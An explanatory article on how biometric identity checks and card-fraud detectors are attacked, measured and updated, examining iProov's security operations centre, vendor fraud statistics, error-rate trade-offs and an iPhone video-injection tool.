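# Threat intelligence and continuous model updating in biometric and fraud-detection systems

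## Biometric and fraud detectors, the attacks on them, and why they are updated

Banks, shops and government agencies rely on automated detectors to decide whether to trust people they never meet. When somebody opens an account from home, one type of detector compares the face in front of the camera with the photo on an identity document and tries to establish that the face belongs to a live person. Another type scores each card transaction for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Attackers of both types change their methods once a method stops working. Operators therefore collect threat intelligence, which is analysed information about who attacks a system and with what tools and methods, and use it to revise their detectors. Continuous updating means doing this routinely.

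### A face check, from camera to decision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the account-opening procedure identity proofing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into steps. The provider collects an identity document and details such as name and date of birth, then checks that the document is authentic and that the details agree with trusted records. Next, it uses the applicant's face to confirm that the applicant is the document's rightful owner. If these checks succeed, it opens the account and sends a notice to an address it has validated. In the fully automated form, no employee takes part, and the provider controls neither the applicant's device nor the room the applicant is in.

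In a face check, the phone or laptop camera first captures an image or a short video. Liveness detection then uses signs such as blinking, facial movement or depth to decide whether a real person is in front of the camera. It runs before the face comparison, as Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Virtual camera detection*, so that the system matches only a genuine sample against the stored one. The comparison can wrongly match two different people or fail to match a person with their own photo. It offers no protection against a fraudster who holds up a good picture of the victim, because that picture shows the right face.

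Device checks test whether the pictures come from a camera at all. They look for a virtual camera (a program that poses as a webcam and plays whatever video its user selects), an emulator (software that imitates a phone on a computer) or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues tested a method that does not analyze the face. A web application requests a change to the camera's picture height or frame rate, then records the reported setting, the actual setting and the time the change took. A physical camera typically needs a moment to reconfigure its hardware. A virtual camera often responds faster, and sometimes reports a new setting without changing the picture.

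The system then combines these results into one decision. Filip Stiglic of the vendor Innovatrics, quoted in Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*, describes weighing signals from the device, the image and the session together on a server, out of the attacker's reach.

### A card payment, from request to dispute

Payments go through more layers, some of which act after the shop has received approval. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes these layers from the card-issuing bank's side. The terminal first checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. The payment is then checked against blocking rules, which are simple if-then statements written by the bank's investigators. One rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. Both sets of checks happen within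 milliseconds, before the payment is authorised.

Once the payment has gone through, software adds the cardholder's history to the payment record, including average spending, the number of transactions that day and the places of earlier purchases. More hand-written rules and a trained model then score the record, and a high score can lead the bank to block the card. Investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments and record whether each was genuine. They can check only a few alerts a day, so they soon ignore alerts from a model that raises too many false alarms.

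Companies that process payments for shops can apply a score earlier. One of them, Stripe, sells a fraud detector called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar scores payments from 0 to 99, where 65 or more is elevated risk and 75 or more is high risk. By default, a payment that scores 92 never reaches the card network. A payment that scores 68 goes ahead, though the shop may be able to queue it for manual review.

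An approved payment can still turn out to be fraud. The cardholder then contests it with the issuing bank, which Stripe's *How disputes work* defines as a dispute. Most disputes lead to a chargeback, the shop may send evidence, and the bank decides. Stripe notes that card networks typically give the cardholder 120 days from the payment to dispute it, so months can pass before anyone knows whether the score was right. Account opening has no equivalent procedure, and the nearest thing is the notice sent to the validated address.

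### How attackers deliver a false face, and what the false face is made of

A presentation attack shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a video playing on another screen, or a mask. An injection attack replaces the camera's data stream with other images or video. In *Injection attack*, Carta (2025) sorts injection methods into two families. In one, the attacker substitutes a fake capture device, such as a virtual camera or an emulator. In the other, a real camera takes pictures, and the attacker swaps them inside the app or on the connection between the app and the server. Kévin Carta runs a testing laboratory, CLR Labs, and edited the European specification for testing defences against injection.

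Carta divides the footage into raw stolen recordings, stolen recordings that the attacker has altered (by swapping a face, for instance) and wholly synthetic faces. Attackers can deliver any of these by either route.

| | Genuine but stolen footage | Footage that AI made or altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Presentation attack** | A victim's selfie video, played on a phone held up to the camera | A deepfake, played the same way |
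| **Injection attack** | The same selfie video, fed in through a virtual camera | A live face swap, fed in through a virtual camera |

People often confuse what an attack shows with how it is delivered. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has listed the deepfake, which is a kind of content, as a type of presentation attack alongside photos, replayed videos and 3D masks, which are kinds of delivery. A detector trained to spot traces of AI generation will find none in a stolen recording of a real person, and such recordings are easy to buy. The *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) from Persona, an identity-checking company, mentions fraud marketplaces that sold identity details, documents and video selfies as a package for $12. Persona also found that attackers injected videos of real people nearly three times as often as AI selfies, though that figure covers only the attempts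 its own checks caught and counts every retry.

The vocabulary varies too. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) describes a talk by Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher who uses "liveness" for the detection of both presentation and injection attacks. The standards use separate names and tests for the two. At the same session, Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium said that vendors disagree about how much of the path from camera to decision they are responsible for protecting. A buyer who hears that a product "has liveness" therefore can't tell which attacks it detects or how much of that path it protects.

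### Two error rates and a threshold

The attack acceptance rate is the share of attacks that a system lets through. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine users or payments that it refuses. Laboratories that test face checks often report the first as APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) and the second as BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate).

Suppose a system handles one million checks and 1% of them are attacks. It accepts 5% of the attacks and refuses 1% of the genuine users.

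- Attacks: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000, of which 10,000 × 0.05 = **500 succeed**.
- Genuine users: 990,000, of whom 990,000 × 0.01 = **9,900 get refused**.

The false rejection rate is one fifth of the attack acceptance rate, but there are about twenty times as many false rejections as accepted attacks because honest people outnumber attackers 99 to 1. Slightly more than half of the 19,400 refusals affect honest people.

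A detector usually outputs a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a score leads to refusal. Imagine that a stricter threshold halves the attack acceptance rate to 2.5% and doubles the false rejection rate to 2%. Now 250 attacks succeed and the system refuses 19,800 genuine users, which is about 40 extra refusals for each extra attack stopped. Whether that is acceptable depends on the business. Persona points out that one wrongly accepted selfie costs some companies a few dollars and others tens of thousands. Stripe describes the same trade-off for card transactions, where blocking more of them reduces fraud but increases false alarms. To lower both error rates at once, the operator needs a better model or an additional source of evidence, such as a device check.

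Neither rate means much without the other. In the CLR Labs test of its injection detection, Innovatrics scored an APCER of zero, which covers only the attacks the laboratory tried, and a BPCER of 1.3%. At that BPCER, the system would refuse 12,870 of the 990,000 genuine users in the example.

### Drift, and an opponent who reacts

Both rates depend on the mix of users and attacks, which changes over time. Some of the change comes from legitimate users. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answer, and it makes an unchanged model less accurate. For example, when a cardholder takes a job in another country, foreign purchases that used to point to fraud no longer do. *Development of New Methods for Detection & Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) proposes handling this kind of drift by estimating the normal range of amounts from a moving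 window of transactions that gives older ones progressively less weight, so that the range follows the cardholder's habits.

Attackers also cause drift in this formal sense, but they do so in response to the detector. According to Carta, attackers feed deepfakes directly into the video stream because playing them on a screen in front of the camera lowers image quality, and the best liveness detectors now recognise screens easily. Persona raises the possibility that people who inject videos of real people are similarly trying to avoid checks for AI content.

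In the example, suppose a tenth of the 10,000 attacks use a new technique that the detector accepts 80% of the time, while it still accepts 5% of the rest. Successful attacks rise from 500 to 1,250 (800 by the new technique and 450 by the old ones). If word spreads and half of all attacks use the new technique, 4,250 succeed, even though the detector and its 1% false rejection rate haven't changed. Unlike a cardholder who moves abroad, a fraudster is looking for the one pattern that the model misses, and learns something from every refusal.

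The number of attacks the system blocks has fallen from 9,500 to 5,750. An operator who counts only blocked attacks would wrongly conclude that fraud was down by about 40%.

### Four things people mean by an update

Suppose the operator does notice. Vendors use "update" or "adapt" for several quite different responses.

The smallest update is a new entry on a block list. When a shop refunds a payment through Stripe and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the email address and the card's fingerprint to that shop's default block lists. This blocks further payments that use the same card or email address, but not those that use a different stolen card and a different address.

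A rule covers a whole class of cases. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* include one that blocks payments that fail the card security code check, unless Radar rates them low risk. People can read a rule and predict its effects, but the Fraud Detection Handbook notes that hand-written scoring rules catch only strategies investigators have already discovered and become hard to maintain.

Moving a threshold changes what happens at a given score without changing the model. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a control that blocks additional elevated-risk and high-risk payments while a shop is under attack, then returns to the usual threshold. The control can work before anyone knows what the attackers are doing. However, it blocks more genuine customers while active and helps little against attacks that the model scores as low-risk.

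Retraining fits the model again on newer data. Only retraining changes how the model scores cases in general, and it takes far more work than adding a line to a list. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that one component of an older Radar model slowed retraining. Simply removing it would have reduced recall, the share of fraud the model catches, by 1.5%, which Stripe's engineers considered unacceptable.

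One action can trigger more than one of these. The shop's fraud report that puts a card on a blocklist also serves as feedback for Stripe's models, so "the system learns from your reports" is true in two senses. Retraining the models has much wider consequences than adding a blocklist entry, which matters for assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on tests and other evidence, that a system meets its stated requirements. A blocklist entry affects one card or one address, so earlier test results remain valid for everything else. A retrained model may decide any case differently, including cases the old version got right, so tests of the old version can't be relied on for the new one.

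### The claim that these systems must keep changing

iProov, a British vendor of face verification, put the case for constant change strongly in iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026). It called approaches that assume constant threats obsolete and perilous, and said organisations must adopt systems that continuously monitor threats and are set up to evolve in response. The payments version appears in Stripe's *AI for fraud detection*: fraud changes quickly, fixed rules struggle to keep up, and models that retrain on new data can adapt. Both companies sell what they recommend here. They may well be right, but their word is weak evidence.

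The claim is also three claims, and they can come apart.

Threat monitoring requires someone to collect and investigate current attacks and recognise new techniques. This is difficult because the attacks that matter most are the ones the detector accepted, as the example of the falling block count shows.

To find out whether a new attack technique works on a particular system, an operator has to try it on that system and measure its acceptance rate separately. An average over all attacks can hide a high rate for the new technique. In the example, when a tenth of attacks used the new technique, the overall acceptance rate was 12.5%, but the rate for the new technique was 80%.

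**Changing the model** is what vendors usually mean by "evolve", and it carries most of the risk. A test may show that the current model already stops the new attack, or that a device check or a rule would deal with it faster. Retraining is worthwhile only if the new version stops more of the current attacks without letting old ones through again or rejecting many more genuine users. A company could monitor attacks and test the model every week, but retrain only when the test results justify it.

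## How a biometric security operations centre collects attacks: iProov

Testing a detector against a new attack requires an example of that attack. iProov collects examples through a security operations centre (SOC), a team that uses monitoring tools to watch live traffic for attacks, investigate them and start the response. Companies have long run SOCs for their computer networks. In September 2020, iProov (2020) announced what it called the world's first SOC for biometrics, named iSOC. Andrew Bud, the company's founder and chief executive, argued that a system is highly vulnerable if its operator can't detect and fix exploits as they emerge. Almost all public information about iSOC comes from iProov, which sells the service.

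### Where the examples come from

The centre collects attacks mainly from live traffic. iProov (2025) says its customers include the US Department of Homeland Security, the UK Home Office and the banks ING and UBS. When one of their users takes a face check, the data goes to iProov's servers for a decision, and the centre monitors all customers' traffic together.

For its 2026 report, iProov combined this live detection with dark-web monitoring, outside threat intelligence, its own research, and red-team tests in which staff play the attacker. A year earlier, the company also took attack tools apart to see how they worked, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud accompli* (2025).

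Dark-web monitoring shows what is on sale, whether or not anyone has used it against an iProov customer. iProov's *Threat Intelligence 2025 One Pager* (2025) reported 31 groups trading in attack methods, the largest with 6,400 users. Groups that sell tools had 23,698 users between them. Biometric Update described these users as some 24,000 "entities selling attack technologies", but most were presumably buyers or onlookers.

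iProov often repeats a figure of 115,000 attack combinations, which comes from its tool analysis. Its *Threat Intelligence Report 2025* (2025) lists 127 face-swap tools, 91 virtual cameras and 10 emulators, and advises buyers to ask vendors which of these "known attack combinations" they have tested. The figure is the product of the three counts (127 × 91 × 10 = 115,570), so it is the number of ways to pick one tool of each kind, and most of those combinations may never have been observed. A vendor doesn't need 115,000 tests, because a check that recognises a particular virtual camera will usually stop it whichever face-swap program supplies the picture. It does need to test some combinations, because one tool can hide the traces of another.

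Unlike analysts of live traffic, red-team testers know which sessions were attacks because they launched them, so they can count the attacks that the system accepted. There is some outside evidence of this work in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. In December 2025 iProov (2025) announced a case study in the catalogue.

### From a suspicious session to a countermeasure

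iProov has published an outline of what happens next, but few of the details that an outsider would need to judge it.

A session can look suspicious because of the information the device sends or because of the picture itself. Gemma Bird, then iProov's head of biometric platform, drew this distinction in a slide presentation, *Identifying, Defending and Protecting Against Emerging Threats to Biometric Face Verification* (2023). She argued that an attacker who controls the device can forge the device's information perfectly, but not the picture. iProov's main picture check flashes an unpredictable sequence of colours on the user's screen and looks for the matching reflection on the face. If the face looks right but the colours don't match, the system treats the session as a spoof.

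The next step is triage. Software runs the protection day to day, and iProov says that once it has identified an attack, trained staff analyse it and approve the response. The company doesn't publish the score at which a session is sent to an analyst or how many sessions analysts review. Both matter because a borderline session that no person examines may never become a labelled example.

Analysts then look for common sources, patterns and methods. Bird reported bursts of hundreds or thousands of injection attacks over short periods. Grouping is useful because a thousand sessions from one program in one afternoon might be a single gang's work. iProov has not explained how it decides that two sessions belong together, or whether its statistics would count those sessions as one attack or a thousand.

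iProov (2024) sorted threats into presentation attacks, digital injection attacks, and AI-generated or synthetic attacks. The first two categories describe how an attack is delivered and the third describes its content, so a face swap sent through a virtual camera is both an injection attack and a synthetic attack.

Confirming the label is harder, because no dispute process follows a face check. The bank or agency may discover months later that an account was fraudulent, but iProov leaves the identifying details with its customers, so the customer would have to report the fraud back to iProov. iProov's public descriptions don't show how often customers do this.

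In the last step, the centre uses machine-learning models to develop countermeasures, which then go back into the verification algorithm, according to iProov's developer documentation. A science team builds them from the findings of the red team, the intelligence team and the team that monitors live traffic. Because the checks run on servers, iProov can release an update to every customer without waiting for users to patch their phones. It hasn't disclosed whether a typical countermeasure is a new rule, a different threshold or a retrained model. It also hasn't disclosed how long the process takes, how many genuine users a new version rejects in tests, or how staff withdraw a bad version.

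iProov says that auditors, including the German testing company TÜV, examined its procedures for monitoring and managing attacks when it sought certification under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. Such an audit is evidence that procedures exist and that staff follow them. It doesn't measure how many new attacks the procedures catch, so the company's promise to keep defences "ahead of the evolving threat landscape" remains an assertion.

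### The argument for checking faces centrally

iProov's case for this design starts from the way criminals share what works. Once a tool gets through somewhere, iProov argues, its users pass it on quickly and others repeat the attack at scale. Defenders must therefore learn from the first few attempts, and the company says this takes a cloud service that handles all customers' traffic, a large and varied customer base, and scientists who can turn observations into updates. A vendor whose software runs on the customer's own premises lacks the first of these. In iProov's words, such a system's security is "static the moment it ships".

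Pooling sessions from many customers helps a vendor detect rare attacks. If a criminal tries a new injection tool once at each of twenty banks that run their own systems, each bank has one odd session among thousands and will probably ignore it. A vendor that processes sessions for all twenty can notice that the odd ones share the same unusual camera timing. Any countermeasure it finds can then protect all the banks.

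"Static" is too strong a word, however, because software on a customer's premises can receive updates, as antivirus programs have for decades, and the customer can agree to send reports back to the vendor. The vendor usually loses speed and a view of the raw traffic. Some customers may accept that loss to keep face data in their own buildings or to test each update before it goes live.

iProov also claims that no other biometric vendor operates anything comparable. At least one rival describes something similar. Smile ID, which verifies identities mainly in Africa, drew its 2026 fraud report from more than 200 million checks in over 35 countries. According to IT-Online's *AI is fueling biometric fraud in southern Africa* (2026), Smile ID's machines and analysts add fraud signals from any client to a network that protects all of them. Smile ID sells that network, so its word deserves the same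 caution as iProov's, but the basic arrangement is evidently not unique.

### The argument for leaving the face on the phone

The privacy objection predates most of these reports. In comments on a draft of the US identity guidelines, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the American Civil Liberties Union urged NIST to move away from repeated, remote collection of biometric data (EPIC and ACLU, 2023). They preferred checks on the user's own device, backed by in-person service or live help. In an on-device check, the phone compares the face with a template stored on the device and sends the bank only the result, so neither the bank nor its vendor receives the biometric data.

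The two groups reasoned that every collection of faces gives thieves something to steal and governments something to misuse. They also expected generative AI to make remote checks steadily easier to fool, pushing vendors and agencies into an arms race of countermeasures. They argued that this race would be bad public policy because constant changes alienate people who need a service, and each new technique may work worse for some demographic groups than for others. They cited reports from migrants and immigrant-rights workers that the face check in CBP One, a US border agency app, failed more often for Black and Indigenous people. The app used liveness detection from iProov, which now says it trains its algorithms on balanced datasets and tests performance across age, gender and skin tone.

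EPIC and the ACLU exaggerated when they called liveness detection an untested technology without standards. Bird's slides from the same year list an international standard for testing presentation attack detection, though she agreed that no standard for injection attacks yet had global recognition.

The centre adds a privacy risk, because analysts need some record of an attack to study it. iProov describes a "Privacy Firewall" in which the customer keeps names and other personal details, and iProov receives a face that it can't link to an identifiable person. This protects against casual misuse by staff, but it is weaker against a thief who has a collection of named photos and could use face-matching software to identify the faces.

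iProov could reply that the alternative only moves the weakness. Its scientists can't inspect what happens on a phone, and an attacker may have taken control of that phone. Bud made this argument in 2022, as Biometric Update's *Digital injection 6x more frequent than biometric presentation attacks* reported: on-device verification invites attackers to hide both who they are and how they attack. The company could add that its colour sequence expires after one use, so a stolen recording won't pass iProov's check a second time. The recording might still work against another company's system, though, and the victim can't change faces.

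The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly talking about different stages of a customer's relationship with the bank. When somebody opens an account, a phone's stored template can't show the bank that the phone's owner is the person on a passport, so someone has to compare the face with the document, remotely or in person. For a customer who returns every week, the on-device check is much more attractive, since the bank already trusts the phone and needs no new picture. If the customer loses the phone, the bank has to establish their identity again. Entrust, a US identity-security company, warns in its *Identity Fraud Report* that account recovery is often the weakest identity check a business runs.

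Smile ID attributes its discovery of hundreds of thousands of coordinated attempts partly to metadata it calls privacy-preserving, and says signals from its software on customers' phones flagged nearly 90% of the fraud it blocked in 2025. If most of those signals describe the device and not the face, a vendor could learn a lot from pooled traffic while keeping few pictures. It would still need pictures to study attacks that leave no trace on the device.

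### What a rise of 1,151% means

The centre's most visible product is an annual report. The 2026 edition led with attacks on iOS, Apple's iPhone operating system. iProov detected 14% more injection attacks on iOS devices in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, 1,151% more in the second half, and 741% more over the whole year.

Those percentages look hard to reconcile, but a little algebra shows when they agree. A rise of 14% multiplies a number by 1.14, a rise of 1,151% by 12.51, and a rise of 741% by 8.41. Let *x* be the share of the 2024 attacks that fell in the first half of that year. Then:

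1.14*x* + 12.51(1 − *x*) = 8.41

*x* = (12.51 − 8.41) / (12.51 − 1.14) = 4.10 / 11.37 ≈ **0.36**

The figures are consistent only if about 36% of the 2024 attacks came in the first half of the year and 64% in the second. For every 100 attacks in 2024, first-half attacks rose from 36 to 41 the next year and second-half attacks from 64 to 800, for a total of 841. A 36/64 split is plausible, but this is a weak check, because any annual rise between 14% and 1,151% would have given a possible split.

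The 100 in that example is invented. iProov gives no absolute count in its press release, on the report's download page (*2026 Threat Intelligence*, 2026) or on its summary page (*Threat Intelligence Report 2026*, 2026). Readers must fill in a form to get the full report. The public figures are consistent with a rise in iOS attacks from 8 to 67 or from 8,000 to 67,000.

An earlier edition shows that a large percentage rise can start from few attacks. iProov announced that native virtual camera attacks, which use camera apps that had reached mainstream app stores, rose 2,665% in 2024. Its one-page summary also gives a rare count, a peak of 785 of these attacks in one week in the second quarter. The average week in 2024 can't have exceeded that peak, and a rise of 2,665% means multiplying by 27.65. If both figures cover the same attacks and iProov compared periods of equal length, the earlier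 average was at most 785 / 27.65, or about 28 attacks a week across all its customers. Biometric Update's *iProov tops 1M daily identity verifications as deepfake threats escalate* reports that iProov later passed a million checks a day. At that volume, 785 attacks in a week would be roughly one check in 9,000.

Even a rare attack could matter a great deal if it succeeded against a border agency. But a small base makes enormous percentage increases easy to produce, and iProov can choose which platforms, techniques and regions to report on. It emphasised a 704% rise in face swaps between the first and second halves of 2023, then virtual cameras for 2024 and iOS for 2025. These figures can't be combined into a trend, because each describes a different attack or a different base.

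Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* called 741% the "overall annual increase" in injection attacks, but the figure covers only those on iOS. The mistake is easy to make because iProov's list of findings says that the surge on iOS devices contributed to "a 741% annual increase" without repeating which attacks the figure covers.

### Why Persona and Entrust report something different

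Persona, the identity-checking company whose fraud report came up earlier, publishes absolute numbers. It took just over 27 million selfies from early 2026 that had failed its checks for fraud-related reasons and sorted them by how they arrived and what they contained (Persona, 2026).

| | No AI content | AI content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presentation attack** | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) | 86.2% |
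| **Injection attack** | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) | 13.8% |
| **Total** | 76.5% | 23.5% | 100% |

Presentation attacks outnumber injection attacks by about six to one, but Bird's slides show five injection attacks for every presentation attack on the web. Taken at face value, the two ratios differ by a factor of about 30.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences between their customers. Persona included companies of various sizes in many industries, and some of them face fraud rings that use bots to submit hundreds of thousands of crude fakes. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says that injection and high-quality AI selfies tend to appear when the target is valuable. iProov concentrates on such targets, namely governments, banks and border agencies. Bird's ratio is also three years older and covers only the web, where an attacker can run a virtual camera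 on an ordinary computer.

Persona also counts attacks differently. It includes retries, so someone who holds the same printed photo up to their phone five times adds five presentation attacks to the table. Its customers set the retry limit and the strictness of the check, and Persona treats every failure in the sample as fraud. Some of the 27 million selfies must therefore belong to honest people who failed a strict check.

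Entrust is closer to iProov in tone but not in its numbers. Entrust's *Is AI outsmarting you?* (2026) reports that injection attacks rose by roughly 40% in a year, but its chart of "suspected" injection attacks shows a step up in late 2023–24 and then a plateau through 2024–25. Both can be true if the rate jumped partway through one year and then stayed level, because the following year's average would still be higher. The 40% would then reflect a rise that had already ended.

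Entrust also calls injection the primary way of submitting deepfakes to biometric systems, but Persona's table doesn't support that as a general rule. In the table, 85% of the 6.4 million selfies with AI content reached the system through a presentation attack, and AI content was about as common among presentation attacks (23%) as among injection attacks (25%). Entrust may mean only the more sophisticated deepfakes, which would fit Tang's remark about valuable targets.

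Entrust's next edition, released on 17 November 2026, put the growth in the volume of injection attacks at 224%. The Business Times' *Deepfake attacks in Asia-Pacific more than double in 2026* (2026) reported that Entrust adjusted its data for differences in clients and industries, but volume can still grow simply because a company handles more checks. If the number of checks doubled and the share that were injection attacks rose by 62%, the volume would rise by 224%.

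Counts can also depend on how attacks are defined. Smile ID recorded more than 100,000 "injection-style" attempts a month in 2025, a category that includes emulators, virtual cameras and manipulated environments. iProov's peak week of 785 native camera attacks corresponds to about 3,400 a month. The roughly thirtyfold difference doesn't measure the relative danger to the two companies' clients, because Smile ID counts a much broader category in a different year and in different countries.

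All three companies sell protection against the attacks they count. iProov's figures support the case for constant monitoring, Entrust's for repeated checks throughout the life of an account, and Persona's for the layered detection it offers. Persona's report is the most useful of the three, mainly because it gives counts, explains what it excluded and lists its limitations.

### The attacks that nobody counted

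Every figure above counts attacks that a detector recognised, plus any honest users it mistook for attackers. The count depends on both the number of attacks and the share the detector catches. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in each of two years. In the first year the vendor catches 10% and reports 1,000. It then improves its detector, catches 90% in the second year and reports 9,000. It would publish a rise of 800%, although the attackers did nothing new and far fewer of their attempts succeeded.

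In September 2025, during the half-year in which the iOS count jumped, iProov's researchers found a specialised tool for injecting video into iPhones. The count may have risen because attackers adopted the tool in large numbers, because the researchers learned to recognise sessions they would previously have missed, or both.

Better detection could explain the whole 12.51-fold rise only if iProov caught no more than 8% (1 / 12.51) of iOS injection attacks in the second half of 2024. If it caught half of them then, attacks grew at least sixfold. Some real growth therefore seems likely, unless the old detector was very poor or iProov's iOS traffic expanded enormously. iProov hasn't published the data needed to rule out either possibility.

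The opposite error, mistaking a fall in detected attacks for a fall in fraud, is more dangerous. iProov calls this the "Low Attack Rate Paradox" and says that, without real-time monitoring, an organisation can't tell whether it is making this error. But monitoring doesn't settle the question by itself, because the detectors it relies on may also miss a new attack that looks like a normal customer's session, however many sessions the centre watches.

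The other sources help here. Red-team testers can measure how many of their own attacks get through, but only for techniques they have thought of. Dark-web monitoring can turn up a tool that has produced no alerts, which is a reason to test that tool at once. Customers can report accounts that proved fraudulent, and analysts can look at how the people behind them passed the biometric check.

Once analysts learn what a new attack looks like, they can also search old sessions to find out when it began and how often it succeeded. To do this, they need the vendor to have kept recordings of sessions that looked normal at the time, nearly all of them from honest people. If the vendor deletes the recordings after a day, it loses most of its chance to count the attacks it missed, but keeping them for a year builds the store of faces that EPIC and the ACLU wanted agencies to avoid.

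## How a new technique is recognised and named: video injection on iPhones

Analysts can search old sessions for an attack only after someone has noticed it. Several groups noticed video injection on iPhones at different times, and they disagreed about how much of it was new.

### The iPhone case, 2022 to 2026

iPhones were for years relatively immune from injected deepfakes, as Biometric Update puts it. Apple restricts what software can do with the camera, so an attacker generally has to jailbreak the phone first, which means removing those restrictions. On a Windows computer, an ordinary virtual camera program may be enough.

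iPhones were never completely immune to video injection. In June 2023, Gemma Bird already named iOS as a target in her slides for eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border and policing databases. iProov had counted 149% more injection attacks in the second half of 2022 than in the first, but that figure combines mobile websites, Android and iOS, so the number on iPhones may have been tiny.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) provides better evidence, from outside the company. It covers tools that researchers collected from darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the tools replaced a device's camera feed, and the supported systems included iOS 11 to 13.3, versions that Apple had superseded years earlier. Although the study appeared in January 2026, the collection ended more than four months before iProov announced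 its find, so somebody was already offering camera injection for iPhones, at least for those running old versions of iOS.

On 17 September 2025, iProov (2025) announced that its threat intelligence team had uncovered a specialised tool for injecting video into iPhones with iOS 15 or later. A separate computer sends a fake face to the app on the phone in place of the camera's picture. The phone must be jailbroken, a detail that iProov attributes to the group behind the tool. iProov named no victim and gave no success rate. It described the tool as being of "suspected" Chinese origin and its appearance as a matter of national security, although CybersecAsia noted that nobody could independently confirm the tool's origin.

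That November, Ralph Rodriguez, president of the competing identity company Daon, objected in *Not an iPhone issue* that anyone can interfere with the camera feed once a phone's protections have been removed. In his view, the tool revealed neither a flaw in iOS nor a new class of threat.

iProov's next annual report went further than the announcement. According to DIGIT, iProov's researchers had seen attackers begin to use the tool in September, and a "Version 2.0" for wider use was in development.

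Rodriguez is right about the class of attack, and the older tools in the World Economic Forum's collection support him. iProov found a known attack extended to newer phones, with the heavy computing moved off the phone. That still matters to a bank that trusted iPhone sessions more than others. A bank that already refused jailbroken phones had less to fear, unless the sellers deliver a version that works without a jailbreak. A promise of one is weak evidence that they will.

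### Sessions unlike anything seen before

An operator can look for new attacks without knowing what they are, by measuring how unusual each session is. An out-of-distribution score is a number that expresses how far a session lies from a reference set of earlier sessions. For a single measurement *x*, with average μ and standard deviation σ in the reference set, a simple score is the number of standard deviations between them:

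*z* = |*x* − μ| / σ

For many measurements at once, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

Here **x** lists the session's measurements, **μ** lists their averages, and the matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. Including which ones vary together makes it possible to detect an unusual combination of individually normal measurements, such as a brand-new phone model with a very old operating system.

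In an invented example of the camera-response test from the first section, genuine phones take 300 milliseconds on average to change a camera setting, with a standard deviation of 40. Known virtual cameras take 20 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A new session that takes 140 milliseconds is (300 − 140) / 40 = 4 standard deviations from the average for genuine phones and (140 − 20) / 10 = 12 from the average for known attacks. A detector that has learned only to recognise the known virtual cameras would probably accept the session, but an analyst should look at it because it is far from both groups.

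The weakness of this method is that it also flags honest people whose sessions are unusual. If one genuine session in a thousand exceeds the threshold, a service that handles a million checks a day produces 1,000 false alarms daily. When a manufacturer releases a new phone, every buyer's sessions may look unusual for a week.

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) examines the phone's motion sensors as an extra way to detect these attacks. A handheld phone always moves slightly, whereas an emulator may report no movement and a phone on a stand may report too little. An attacker who injects video into a real iPhone could hold it naturally, but the phone's movements probably wouldn't match those in the video. The paper's public dataset, CanSelfie, includes stationary recordings and recordings shifted in time to imitate such mismatches.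 These recordings are stand-ins for attacks, so good results on them wouldn't show how well the method detects real ones.

A score of this kind cannot detect an attack that consists of normal behaviour. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) summarises one such attack from the September 2026 threat report by Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. A fraudster lured victims to a lookalike website that passed them on to a real identity check. After the victims completed the check, the fraudster captured the approved session and reused it on another machine. The face and camera were genuine and only the later change of device was odd, so a system that scores the selfie alone cannot detect the attack.

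### The arrest in Murcia

Analysts can also recognise an attack by a device, a background or a timing pattern that several sessions share. A case in Spain involved both this method and a much older one, in which a person notices something strange.

In August 2026, police in Murcia arrested a man they accuse of impersonating more than 30 real people to obtain electronic signature certificates for use in later frauds. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* reports that he made 38 attempts. He appeared in the certificate issuer's verification videos with a forged identity card while software changed his face in real time to match the card's photo. During one live call the software lagged, and the issuer's security staff saw the suspect's own face for about a second.

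Police say their inquiry began after the issuer detected multiple fraudulent requests, although most headlines credited the glitch. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) likewise refers to a "string" of suspicious requests. Neither account makes clear whether the glitch came before or after the issuer noticed the pattern. The glitch gave investigators a face, but they also followed emails and payments, and found more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices.

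Those lines show why clusters are hard for a single organisation to see. Each application could use a new phone number, so an issuer that recorded only the number couldn't link the applications. A telephone company can see which numbers share a handset, but doesn't know that somebody is using them to apply for certificates.

Police haven't said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, so it isn't clear how well the issuer's checks worked. If staff could see the real face in one call out of 38, and every call carried the same risk of exposure, a fraudster who made a single call would escape notice 97% of the time. The true rate is unknown, but a sign this rare would mainly catch people who make repeated attempts.

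Staff can notice things that nobody told them to look for, which is a good reason to keep some people in the process. But a fully automated check has no staff watching, and better video-altering software will lag less. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues that injection detection could have defended this process. This is plausible because the altered video had to enter the call through software, but the published police account doesn't describe the route or any detection the issuer already had.

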